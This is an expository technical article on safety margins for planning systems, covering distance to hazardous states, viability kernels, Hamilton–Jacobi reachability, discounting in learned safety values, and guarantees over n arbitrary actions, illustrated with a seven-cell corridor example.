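# Safety margins in planning: distance to hazardous states, tolerance of n arbitrary actions, and safe exploration

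## What a safety margin means for a system that plans

A safety margin is the gap between what a system has to withstand and what would make it fail. The term comes from engineering, where it usually concerns a load, such as the weight on a bridge or the pressure in a boiler. In a system that plans, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a software agent carrying out a task with many steps, a decision may fail instead. The margin measures how much error the system's present situation allows before harm becomes unavoidable. It can be expressed as a distance from a hazard, a number of wrong actions, or a number of faults that a corrected plan can tolerate.

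If engineers expect a bridge to carry at most 10 tonnes and it can hold 30, it has a reserve of strength. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give the two usual measures of this reserve. The safety factor is the ratio of the largest load that causes no failure to the largest expected load, which is 3 for this bridge. The safety margin is the difference between the two loads, which is 20 tonnes. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles from the safety literature into four families, and both measures belong to the family called "safety reserves". The other three are inherently safe design (an airship without hydrogen), safe fail (a fuse) and procedural safeguards such as audits and training. A designer who relies on a reserve does not remove the hazard but keeps the system at a distance from it.

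An alternative to keeping reserves is to calculate the probability of failure and push it below some threshold. Doorn and Hansson (2011) compared the two approaches in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* and concluded that they complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, but in most applications uncertainty prevents it from yielding an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Hansson had already argued in *Safe Design* (2006) that it is unworkable to define safe design as design that reduces or minimises risk in the numerical sense used in probabilistic analysis.

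People face risk when they don't know the outcome but know how probable each outcome is, and uncertainty when they don't know the probabilities either, or know them only in part. Designers of planning systems often face uncertainty, since hardly anyone can state how often a planner will choose badly in a situation that nobody foresaw. A safety margin that holds for any wrong choice can be set without knowing that frequency.

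### From load to decision

Structural engineers have also had to deal with faulty decisions. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing for the Institution of Structural Engineers in 1993, objected to the emphasis on partial safety factors in the new European codes. These are the separate multipliers that a code applies to loads and to material strengths. They argued that adjusting the factors affects serviceability and cost, while gross error in design or construction presents the greatest risk to the public. This is their opinion, and their summary gives no count of collapses to support it. But they point to a risk that a reserve against heavy lorries doesn't cover, since extra steel in the deck does little about a support that someone drew in the wrong place.

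For a planner, the load is the number of wrong decisions it makes, and the strength is the number the situation can tolerate. Designers normally expect zero errors, so the safety factor, which divides strength by load, is undefined, and only the difference between the two is useful. A planner's margin also changes with every move, while a bridge's stays roughly constant. The same car with the same software has plenty of room for error on an empty road and very little beside a lorry on a narrow bridge.

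Varshney and Alemzadeh carry safety reserves over to machine learning in another way. Let θ stand for what the designers do not know about how the training data match the cases the model will meet. Write $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected loss of a model $h$, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the expected loss of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen. A robust method then picks $h$ so as to limit one of these two quantities:

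$$\max_{\theta} \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor, and the difference corresponds to a safety margin. Guarding against the worst θ reflects the same attitude as guarding against the worst action. But the formula treats the model's predictions as separate cases, whereas each decision a planner makes determines the situation it faces in the next.

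That dependence is why long sequences cause concern. The position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes that regulators judge AI agents by how autonomously they operate. It argues that people can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, and that combinations of a few actions may still carry low risk, but that nobody can be certain the risk stays low over a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions. The premise about single actions is generous, since some are catastrophic, though the paper restricts the claim to "normal states".

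Even a planner that rarely makes errors should be expected to make one somewhere in a long run. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) expresses reliability in "nines", where an event with success probability $p$ has $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 99.99% is four nines. If a planner has four nines per action and its errors are independent, it completes 10,000 actions without an error only about 37% of the time. The consequences of an error depend heavily on the state in which it happens.

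### States, actions and hazards

A *state* is the situation the system is in. For a car, this might be its position, its speed and the positions of everything nearby. An *action* is a choice the system can make in that state, such as braking, and a *transition* is the resulting move to the next state. The transition may depend partly on chance. For example, the same pressure on the brake stops a car sooner on dry asphalt than on ice. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Brake if anything is within 50 metres, otherwise hold the speed" is a crude policy.

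A system *plans* when it uses a model of the transitions to predict where its actions would lead before it takes them. It *learns by trial* when it acts, observes what follows and adjusts its policy. DeepMind (2019) drew this contrast in discussing safety. Its agent used model-predictive control, which searches for a good sequence of actions, carries out the beginning of it and then plans again from the resulting state. Because such an agent anticipates the consequences of its actions, it can avoid unsafe states during deployment, whereas a pure trial-and-error learner may have to visit a state to find out that it is unsafe. This advantage holds only where the model is accurate. A system without a good model often has to try things to get one. *Safe exploration* is trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn, without entering hazardous states.

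A *hazardous state* is one that counts as harm or failure and that the system must never enter, such as one in which a car has hit a pedestrian or a tank has overflowed. Hendrycks and Mazeika, following general risk analysis, instead call a hazard a source of danger, so the hazard in a chemical plant is the dangerous material. In planning, it is more convenient to apply the word to states, because a planner can compute with them. Somebody has to list the hazardous states, and calculating margins won't reveal any that are missing from the list.

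An *unrecoverable state* is one from which no policy can be sure of avoiding the hazardous states. This includes the hazardous states themselves, and all other states are recoverable. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a concrete wall is undamaged but already in an unrecoverable state. The definition is strict because it requires certainty. If the car will stop in time only on a dry road, and nobody knows whether the road is dry, the state is unrecoverable. For a planner, the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states matters more than the boundary of the hazardous states, because the last choice that could prevent the harm may come well before the harm occurs.

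### A corridor of seven cells

A toy example has all of these parts. A robot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. In each cell it can choose to move left, stay or move right. There is a wall beyond cell 6, and a robot that tries to move into it stays where it is. Cell 0 is a drop. Cell 1 is slippery, and a robot there slides into cell 0 whatever it does.

| Robot is in | Left leads to | Stay leads to | Right leads to | Kind of state |
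|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | hazardous (and so unrecoverable) |
| Cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unrecoverable |
| Cells 2 to 5 | the next lower cell | the same cell | the next higher cell | recoverable |
| Cell 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | recoverable |

The corridor is deterministic, so each action in each cell has only one result. Cells 2 to 6 are recoverable because the robot can choose to stay in them forever. A robot in cell 1 has not yet fallen and would look fine on camera, but it will fall whichever of its three actions it takes.

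### Three different questions about margin

People who ask how safe a planner's situation is may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can come apart.

A safety margin can be the distance to a hazard, measured in metres, seconds or moves. This is often the easiest margin to obtain, but it depends on a good map. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a similar problem in classification, where a model sorts cases into categories. Engineers often use a case's distance from the boundary between two categories to judge how confident the model can be. That is reasonable where there are plenty of training examples, but where there are none, the boundary's position reflects only assumptions built into the model, and the distance is close to meaningless. A robot can make the same mistake if it measures its distance to the nearest *known* drop in a building it has hardly seen.

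The *action margin* is the largest n such that the system is still in a recoverable state after any n arbitrary actions in a row. An *arbitrary action* is any action available in the state, including the worst one. Imagine that a stranger takes the robot's controls for n moves and then hands them back. If n is within the action margin, then whatever the stranger's intent, and even if nobody corrects anything during those moves, some policy can still keep the robot out of the drop once it regains control.

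One way to measure a plan's safety margin is to count how many scattered faults it can tolerate if it corrects itself between them. A *fault* is a single step at which another action replaces the intended one. For example, a robot tries to go right, but a wheel slips and it goes left. Its policy then resumes control and can recover before the next slip. The *breaking point* of a policy is the smallest number of faults that can make it fail its requirement, which may be only to avoid hazardous states or may include more, such as reaching a goal. The breaking point depends on both the policy and the starting state, so two robots in the same cell can have different breaking points if one recovers better than the other.

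The appropriate safety measure depends on how errors occur. A frozen sensor or a bad software update produces a run of wrong actions with no correction, so the action margin is the relevant measure. Wheels that slip now and then, or a language model that occasionally misreads an instruction but detects the error at the next step, produce scattered faults. Even if a system handles occasional faults well, two consecutive mistakes may still lead to disaster.

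### The idea in the agendas of 2015 to 2017

In the mid-2010s, several groups listed problems they wanted AI safety researchers to work on. Safety margins are mostly implicit in these lists. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the general form of a guarantee, which is that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the corridor, ψ could be that the robot never enters cell 0, and φ could be that the map is correct and that every action is the one the policy selected. A safety margin weakens the second assumption, so that the guarantee holds even if a stated number of actions go wrong.

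Russell and colleagues also point out that a system with a valid proof can still behave badly, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirement may be a poor statement of what people want. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Safety margins have the same weaknesses, so a tolerance of n wrong actions may give no protection if it was computed on a wrong map or for an incomplete list of hazards.

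*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is a longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on the risks of powerful technologies. The survey does not discuss how many arbitrary actions a system can tolerate, even in section 3.5.2, on safe and unsafe agent architectures, where the question would fit naturally. According to that section, it is generally impossible to predict the exact behaviour of complex software with less computation than running it takes, so safety research should aim to show that behaviour has certain properties, "for example keeping certain behavioral parameters within certain bounds". One could read a margin into that phrase, as the room left before a parameter reaches its bound. The section then covers guarantees for the separate modules of an agent, systems that only answer questions, and what happens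 to an architecture that modifies itself. The preceding section, 3.5.1, contains two related ideas: goals that call for plans of limited scope, and the open question of whether "agent respect for the unknown" could work as a safety mechanism.

Richard Mallah's map of the field, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), comes closer. Mallah wrote it as input for a workshop and warned that most of the techniques in it were still exploratory. Under safe exploration he lists "bounded exploration", which means finding the regions of the state space where mistakes are relatively inconsequential or recoverable, and exploring only there. This turns the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable states into a rule for a learner, and Mallah cites existing methods that applied it step by step in unknown environments without getting into irreversible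 situations. The entry does not cover how many mistakes the region allows. A neighbouring entry mentions "intrinsic fear", a learned estimate of how close, in steps, a state is to catastrophe, which is one way to measure distance to a hazardous state.

The landscape also calls fault-tolerance a hallmark of robustness, in an entry on error-tolerant agents. That entry is mostly about wrong goals or flawed designs, not faults within a plan, and its remedy is an agent that lets people correct it. Margins did not become a standard heading soon afterwards. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika named redundancy, layered defences, transparency, minimal permissions, loose coupling, separation of duties and fail-safes as safe design principles for AI. Loose coupling is the nearest of these to a margin, because components that depend less tightly on one another leave more time to readjust when something goes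 wrong.

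## Measuring the distance from a state to a hazard

"Distance to a hazard" can mean the metres between a robot and a drop, the number of actions that would take the robot over the edge, or how close the robot would come to the edge if it did its best to stay away. In the corridor these measures nearly agree, because the robot covers one cell per action and can stop almost anywhere. They differ more for most machines, which can't stop that easily.

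### Physical distance and momentum

A laser scanner can measure physical distance many times a second without a model of how the machine moves. For a slow machine, this distance is often good enough. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his textbook on planning, LaValle notes that at low speeds the states that lead inevitably to a collision are nearly the same as the collision states.

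The safety margin depends on speed as well as position. A car ten metres from a wall is in no danger if it is parked, but it cannot stop in time if it is driving at the wall at 100 km/h. The distance needed to stop is $v^2/(2b)$ for speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$. If $b$ is 8 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h. At 20 metres from the wall, a driver doing 50 km/h therefore has about 8 metres to spare, and a driver doing 100 km/h is about 28 metres short.

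Dividing distance by speed gives the time left before impact, which is a better measure than distance alone, but no single threshold in seconds suits every speed. To stop before impact, the car must begin braking at least 0.9 seconds away from the obstacle at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds away at 100 km/h. Direction also matters, since a car driving away from an obstacle is safe from it at any speed.

### Counting actions

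The *action count* from one state to another is the fewest actions that could take the system there. It applies even where physical distance doesn't, such as when a software agent is two commands away from deleting the only copy of a database. Because it is based on the system's transitions, it accounts for momentum as long as the state includes speed.

Unlike a distance in metres, the number of actions between two states depends on the direction of travel. In the corridor, a robot in cell 2 can reach the drop in two actions (left, then anything), but no number of actions brings it back from the drop to cell 2. Often the way back exists but is slow. A painter on the tenth rung of a ladder is one slip from the ground, but needs ten steps to climb back up. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy spaceship that hovers over ground where gravity is stronger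 near the surface. At one height, only one of its three actions still prevents a crash, and none leads back to the heights above. Estimating the margin by timing the trip from danger to safety will therefore overestimate it, perhaps by a lot.

The count of actions should also run to the nearest unrecoverable state rather than to the hazard itself. A robot in cell 1 is one action from the drop but has no margin, because all three of its actions end in cell 0. Cell 2 was the last place where it could still avoid the drop. Measured to the nearest unrecoverable state, the count is 0 in cell 1, 1 in cell 2 and 5 in cell 6. In a system without chance, the action margin of a recoverable state is one less than this count. Physical distance should be measured to the same endpoint, which for a fast car lies a full stopping distance before the wall.

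### Working backwards from the hazard

A planner with a list of hazardous states and a model of the transitions can compute the unrecoverable states by working backwards. It starts with the set $U_0$ of hazardous states. In each round it adds every state in which all actions have at least one possible result inside the set:

$$U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a, \text{ some possible next state lies in } U_k \,\}$$

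The calculation ends when a round adds nothing. In the corridor, $U_0$ contains cell 0, and the first round adds cell 1. The second round adds nothing, because a robot in cell 2 can stay where it is. If a draught could push a robot in cell 2 one cell to the left whatever action it chose, even one time in a thousand, the second round would add cell 2 as well. The definition requires recovery to be certain, so a state is unrecoverable if every action has at least one possible result that is already in the set.

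If there are finitely many states, the calculation always ends, because each round either adds a state to the set or is the last. Stopping early is dangerous because the set then leaves out some doomed states, and the planner treats them as recoverable.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) does the same calculation but starts with all pairs of a state and an action that don't immediately fail. The algorithm deletes the pairs that lead outside the remaining states, then the states that have no pairs left, and repeats until the set of states stops changing. The remaining states form the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. All other states are unrecoverable.

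The viability kernel, from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, is the set of starting states from which a system can remain acceptable forever. The acceptable states need not concern collisions. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) applies the kernel to ecosystems and gives two ways to approximate it. The first is the set of states from which the system can last $k$ steps, which always contains the kernel and shrinks as $k$ grows. The second is any set of acceptable states that some policy can keep the system inside forever, which always lies within the kernel. Engineers rely on the second when they program a robot to stop and stand still. If standing still is safe, they know some of the states in the kernel, even if they don't know how far it extends.

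Robotics has a similar set, derived differently. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles, and the paper applies it to robots with limited sensing, which may meet obstacles that aren't on their map. LaValle uses the example of a small aeroplane flying into a cave to show how large the set can be. If no manoeuvre can avoid a crash inside, the set includes every state in the cave and every state outside from which the plane can't avoid flying in.

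When each action has one known result, the inevitable collision states are exactly the unrecoverable states for the hazard of collision. When results are uncertain, the two can differ. For example, a car that can stop in time only if the road is dry is in an unrecoverable state, but a collision isn't inevitable.

Computing either set for a real robot is hard. LaValle wrote that planners had no practical way to tell accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reported that most approximations are either overly conservative or fail to give proper guarantees. The paper adapted an algorithm for viability kernels to the problem, first with fixed obstacles and then with moving ones. It concluded that ensuring safety forever is impossible in general, but it did so in two special cases.

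### The safety value

The unrecoverable set gives a yes or no for each state. The *safety value* adds a quantity. Let $g(s)$ be the signed distance from state $s$ to the hazard, positive outside it and negative inside. The safety value is then the closest approach to the hazard along the future path, when the system follows the policy that keeps this approach as distant as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{policies}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

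For the car and the wall, the best policy is to brake as hard as possible, and the safety value is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 20 metres from the wall, the safety value is +8 metres at 50 km/h and −28 metres at 100 km/h, if $g$ counts depth inside the wall as negative. The sign indicates whether the state is recoverable, and the size indicates by how much. The value depends on the choice of $g$, so a safety value of 8 for one machine isn't comparable with the same value for another.

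The maximum over policies looks hard to compute, but it follows from a relation between neighbouring states. The closest approach on the best path is either the present distance or the closest approach from the next state onwards, whichever is smaller:

$$V(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. A planner can start with $V = g$ everywhere and apply this relation to all states until no value changes. In the corridor, let $g(0) = -1$ and $g(x) = x$ for the other cells. The first pass changes $V(1)$ from 1 to $\min\{1, -1\} = -1$, and the second changes nothing.

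| Cell | Distance to the drop, in cells | Fewest actions to the drop | Fewest actions to an unrecoverable state | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Between cells 1 and 2, the safety value jumps from −1 to 2 at the boundary of the unrecoverable states, although the distance to the drop changes by only one cell. The safety value measures how close the best policy must come to the hazard, so it assumes that the system makes no further mistakes. Cell 2 therefore has a seemingly safe value of 2 even though one wrong action from there is fatal. A designer worried about wrong decisions also needs the action count, which measures how quickly the worst policy could reach the hazard.

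### Adding a worst-case disturbance

The car's safety value depended on dry asphalt. To cover what the designer doesn't know, the calculation can include a *disturbance*, an influence on the transition that the system doesn't control. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, list gusts of wind, hostile agents and unmodelled friction as examples. The calculation then becomes a game. The system picks the action that makes the safety value as high as possible, and an imagined opponent picks the disturbance that makes it as low as possible:

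$$V(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\; \max_a \min_d V(s') \,\}$$

The opponent moves second in each round, so it can respond to the action in that round but not to later ones. Suppose the road may be icy, which would limit the car's braking to 2 metres per second squared. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 48 metres on ice, so adding ice to the list of things that might go wrong lowers the value at 20 metres from the wall from +8 to −28, even though the car's position and speed are the same. A car doing 100 km/h on a dry road has the same value at that distance.

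The designer has to set limits on the disturbance, and the guarantee holds only within them. If the limits are too narrow, a stronger gust than expected can invalidate the guarantee, and if they are too wide, the robot can become too cautious to be useful. Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that among many people the set of inevitable collision states is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed if it is low enough. This lets the robot move through a crowd, but it again requires probabilities, in this case of how people will walk.

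### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Real machines move continuously through positions and speeds. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safety value for such systems. In place of the relation between neighbouring states, it has a partial differential equation, written here for the period up to a final time $T$:

$$\min\Bigl\{\, g(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \Bigr\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = g(x)$$

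The function $f$ gives the rate at which the state $x$ changes under action $u$ and disturbance $d$. At every state and moment, the smaller of the two terms must be zero. If $V$ equals $g$, the closest approach is now. Otherwise it is still ahead, and the value stays constant along the path that the best action and the worst disturbance produce. The states with $V \le 0$ are called the *backward reachable tube*, which corresponds to the unrecoverable states for a limited period. The solution also gives a policy, because the maximising action in each state is the one that best preserves safety.

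The standard solvers lay a grid over the state space and compute $V$ at every point. With 100 points along each dimension, the grid has a million points in three dimensions, ten billion in five and a trillion in six. At four bytes per point, storing $V$ for a single moment in time takes 4 megabytes, 40 gigabytes and 4 terabytes respectively. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five state variables, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) still puts it at typically fewer than six. A rigid body moving freely in space needs twelve: three for position, three for orientation, and a rate of change for each.

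Because the values take a lot of computation, engineers usually compute them in advance and have the robot look them up. Shih, Meier and Rai point out in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that a safe set computed this way becomes inaccurate, and possibly dangerous, if the robot doesn't behave as the model predicted.

A grid can give wrong answers even within the practical limit. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, explain that the usual solutions become exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, and that at any finite spacing they may classify unsafe states as safe. Their method moves the centre of each cell one step forward under an action, then draws a ball around the result large enough to contain every state that the rest of the cell could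 reach under that action. Assuming the worst case within the ball gives a lower bound on the value and, if the system has a finite set of actions, assuming the best case gives an upper bound. If the two bounds leave a cell undecided, the method splits the cell and tries again. A state that the lower bound marks as safe is safe, provided that the model is right. The largest of the five systems they tested had five dimensions, so the method makes grids more reliable but does not greatly increase the number of dimensions they can handle.

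### Discounting, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning also avoids the grid, by improving estimates from sampled transitions. It needs an update rule that leads to the right answer from any starting guess. A *contraction mapping* does this because each update shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor, so all guesses converge to the same solution.

The relation $V(s) = \min\{g(s), \max_a V(s')\}$ is not a contraction, so repeated updates may not correct a wrong initial guess. Suppose a learner in the corridor starts with the guess that every cell has the value −1, which means that the hazard is unavoidable from everywhere. In cell 6 the update gives $\min\{6, -1\} = -1$. It gives −1 in every other cell too, so the guess never changes. A planner that starts from $V = g$ avoids this problem, but a learner that starts from the arbitrary output of an untrained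 network may not.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\}$$

This version is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution. Fisac and colleagues compared their learned solutions with analytic and numerical ones, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions, far too many for grid-based methods.

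Discounting can make an unsafe cell look safe. In the corridor, cells 2 to 6 keep their values and cell 0 stays at −1. For cell 1 the equation gives $(1-\gamma)\cdot 1 + \gamma \cdot (-1) = 1 - 2\gamma$, which is positive when γ is below 0.5. With γ = 0.9 the value is −0.8, which is too high but has the right sign. With γ = 0.4 it is +0.2, and a robot that judges safety by the sign will walk onto the slippery cell.

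One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With γ = 0.4, the episode has a 60% chance of ending before the robot slides, and an episode that ends early counts as a success. The discounted value is never lower than the true one, because it averages the true relation with the present distance $g(s)$, which is at least as large. Discounting can therefore make a state seem safer than it is, which is the worse kind of error for a safety measure.

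A γ of 0.9 may be too small, because the γ needed depends on how far ahead the harm lies. Suppose the slippery stretch were longer and ran along the edge of the drop, so that $g$ is 1 at every point of it. A robot that will fall in $k$ steps then has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With γ = 0.9, this is positive when the fall is at least seven steps away, and with γ = 0.99, when it is at least 69 steps away. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second takes 69 steps in less than a second and a half.

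The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. This brings the discounted value closer to the true one, but it also weakens the contraction, so training becomes less stable. Hsu and colleagues avoided the optimism for tasks in which the system must also reach a target. In these tasks, an episode that ends early counts as a failure unless the system is already at the target, so discounting makes the estimate too cautious. Tabbara and colleagues, also for tasks with a target, multiply each future distance by $\gamma^t$. This factor is positive and can't change the distance's sign, so the boundary stays in the right place for every γ. Without a target this doesn't work, because if a robot stays in cell 2 forever, the discounted distances 2, 2γ, 2γ², ... shrink towards zero and the safe cell ends up on the boundary.

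Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount of Fisac and colleagues ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update meant to keep the original boundary and reports that its results closely matched Hamilton–Jacobi solutions in numerical experiments.

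### Counting the actions that keep failure avoidable

The safety value requires someone to design a function $g$, which can be hard. For a walking robot, it is not obvious what "distance from falling over" should mean. Heim and colleagues use a safety measure that doesn't need $g$. It counts the actions in a state after which the system can still avoid failure forever, or measures the size of the set of such actions if actions vary continuously. In the corridor, cells 0 and 1 score 0, cell 2 scores 2 (stay and right), and cells 3 to 6 score 3. The system should choose carefully in a state with a low score. The score doesn't measure how far away the hazard is, so cell 3 looks as safe as cell 6.

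Heim and colleagues state that a system at a given safety level can keep choosing actions that maintain it. This is true when the level requires only one safe action, but it can fail for higher levels. For example, a state might have two actions that both lead to a second state, where one action is safe and the other fatal. The first state scores 2 and the second scores 1, so the system can't keep its score for even one step. To find levels the system can maintain, a planner would have to treat all lower-scoring states as hazardous and repeat the backward calculation.

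A system can also learn the measure without a model of its transitions. After each action, it observes the next state and whether it has failed. An action that leads to failure gets the score 0, and any other action gets the current estimate for the state it led to. Zeros therefore spread backwards from failures, much as the unrecoverable set grows in the exact calculation. A Gaussian process, which predicts a value and its uncertainty from nearby samples, estimates the scores of actions not yet tried in a given state. The system picks the action with the most uncertain score among those predicted to be safe with enough confidence, and the required confidence rises over time.

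Heim and colleagues ran this on two simulated systems, both small enough to check by brute force:

- For a hovering spaceship with one state variable, its height, and one action, its thrust, they deliberately began with a bad initial estimate. After 250 samples the learned measure had nearly converged to the true one, with a failure rate of 8%, or about 20 crashes.
- For a running robot reduced to a point mass on a springy leg, the action was the angle at which the leg lands. The learner started near a running cycle known to work. After 500 samples it had found a cautious but nearly complete approximation of the safe pairs of state and action, again with 8% failures, or about 40.

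Many of the runner's failures occurred where the measure changes abruptly but the Gaussian process predicted a gradual change. Forty falls are harmless in simulation, and perhaps acceptable for a small, soft robot. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for systems where failures are "costly but not critical", and they name scaling to more dimensions as a key challenge.

### Safety values in high dimensions

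Most recent work on that challenge uses neural networks to approximate the safety value. DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains a network that takes a state and a time and outputs $V$. Training needs no examples of correct values. It picks random states and times, measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the computation required depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of dimensions. A problem with 50 dimensions and a smooth boundary may therefore be easier than one with ten dimensions and a jagged boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach still has trouble with high-dimensional systems whose dynamics and constraints are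 complex.

The equation alone can be a weak guide for training the network. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes an approach in which a planner also solves the problem over a short horizon from many states, and the network is trained to match the planner's values as well as satisfy the equation. Another difficulty is the game against the disturbance, whose solution has a simple formula only for some systems. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) solves the game numerically during training, so the method also covers systems without such a formula.

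Feng and colleagues use the relation between successive states instead of the differential equation. They divide time into short windows and train a network for each, starting with the last window and freezing each network before training the one for the preceding window. For a large class of machines, the safest action is at one end of its range, such as full left or full right, so they find it by comparing the estimated values of the states that the two extremes lead to. They do the same for the disturbance, which avoids the instability that often comes from training two opposed policies against each other. After training each window's network, they simulate the learned policies and correct the network, with an extra penalty where it classified a state as safe but the simulation ended in failure.

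Feng and colleagues report accurate values on test problems of up to 80 dimensions and more stable training than earlier learned methods. They also trained a racing car on sensor inputs with more than 16,000 dimensions and transferred the result to a physical model car, which avoided collisions in real time.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but obtains a contraction differently. The learner follows a recorded path for a random number of steps, tracks the worst moment so far, and only sometimes adds its own estimate of what comes after. The probability of adding the estimate falls as the number of steps grows, which makes the update a contraction. A separate parameter, λ, sets the average number of steps (100 when λ = 0.99), and the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as λ approaches 1. The method no longer has to balance stability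 against accuracy with a single parameter.

Chen and colleagues tested this method on a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, and among moving obstacles. The method located the boundary of the safe states and estimated the margin more accurately than the one-step discounted method. But they compute the value for one given walking policy and do not maximize it over all policies. If the value marks a state as unsafe, this policy will fail from there, but another might have saved the robot. To label states for the comparison, they also assumed that a robot upright at the end of a recording would stay safe from then on, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

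None of these networks has the guarantee that a sound grid provides. *ConDR* (2026) notes that a neural solution is exact only if its error is zero over the whole state space, which no finite training run achieves. It adds that anyone who deploys such a solution needs protection against unsafe states that it labels safe, and therefore aims for a conservative approximation. Hsu and colleagues had earlier treated the learned policy as untrusted, with a supervisor that checks its proposed actions by predicting where they lead.

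## Guaranteeing safety over n arbitrary actions

The action margin is how many arbitrary actions in a row the system can take and still recover. To find it, a planner needs only the set of unrecoverable states and the list of transitions.

### Nested sets of states

Let $R_0$ be the set of all recoverable states. Smaller sets inside it follow one at a time:

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, s \in R_k : \text{for every action } a, \text{ every possible next state lies in } R_k \,\}$$

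In the corridor, $R_0$ contains cells 2 to 6. Cell 2 is missing from $R_1$ because moving left from it leads to cell 1, which is unrecoverable. Cell 3 is missing from $R_2$ because moving left leads to cell 2. Each round removes one more cell, until $R_4$ contains only cell 6 and $R_5$ is empty.

Starting from a state in $R_n$ guarantees that the system will be in a recoverable state after any n actions, whatever their outcomes. The proof is by induction. For n = 0, the system has not moved, and $R_0$ contains only recoverable states. Suppose the guarantee holds for some n, and take a state in $R_{n+1}$. By the definition of $R_{n+1}$, any first action leads into $R_n$, whatever its outcome. The guarantee for n covers the remaining n actions, so the guarantee also holds for n + 1.

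The same argument shows that the system stays recoverable at every step. This matters because some systems can enter a hazardous state and leave it again. A car that has hit a cyclist and driven on may be well placed to avoid further collisions, but no route through the accident counts as safe, because hazardous states are never in $R_0$.

No state outside $R_n$ has this guarantee. If a recoverable state lies outside $R_n$, some action can lead to a state outside $R_{n-1}$, from which some action can lead to a state outside $R_{n-2}$, and so on. The system can therefore leave $R_0$ within n actions, so the action margin of a state is the largest n for which $R_n$ contains it.

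The recursion is standard. Gao, Abate and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis*, use it in checking whether a system meets a formal specification. They start from any set of states, repeatedly discard states with a successor outside the set, and prove that the process converges on the largest set the system can never leave. They use the limit of this process, while action margins come from the intermediate sets. In the corridor the limit is empty, because a stranger with enough moves can push the robot into the drop from anywhere. With a locked gate between cells 3 and 4, cells 4 to 6 would belong to every $R_n$ and have an infinite margin.

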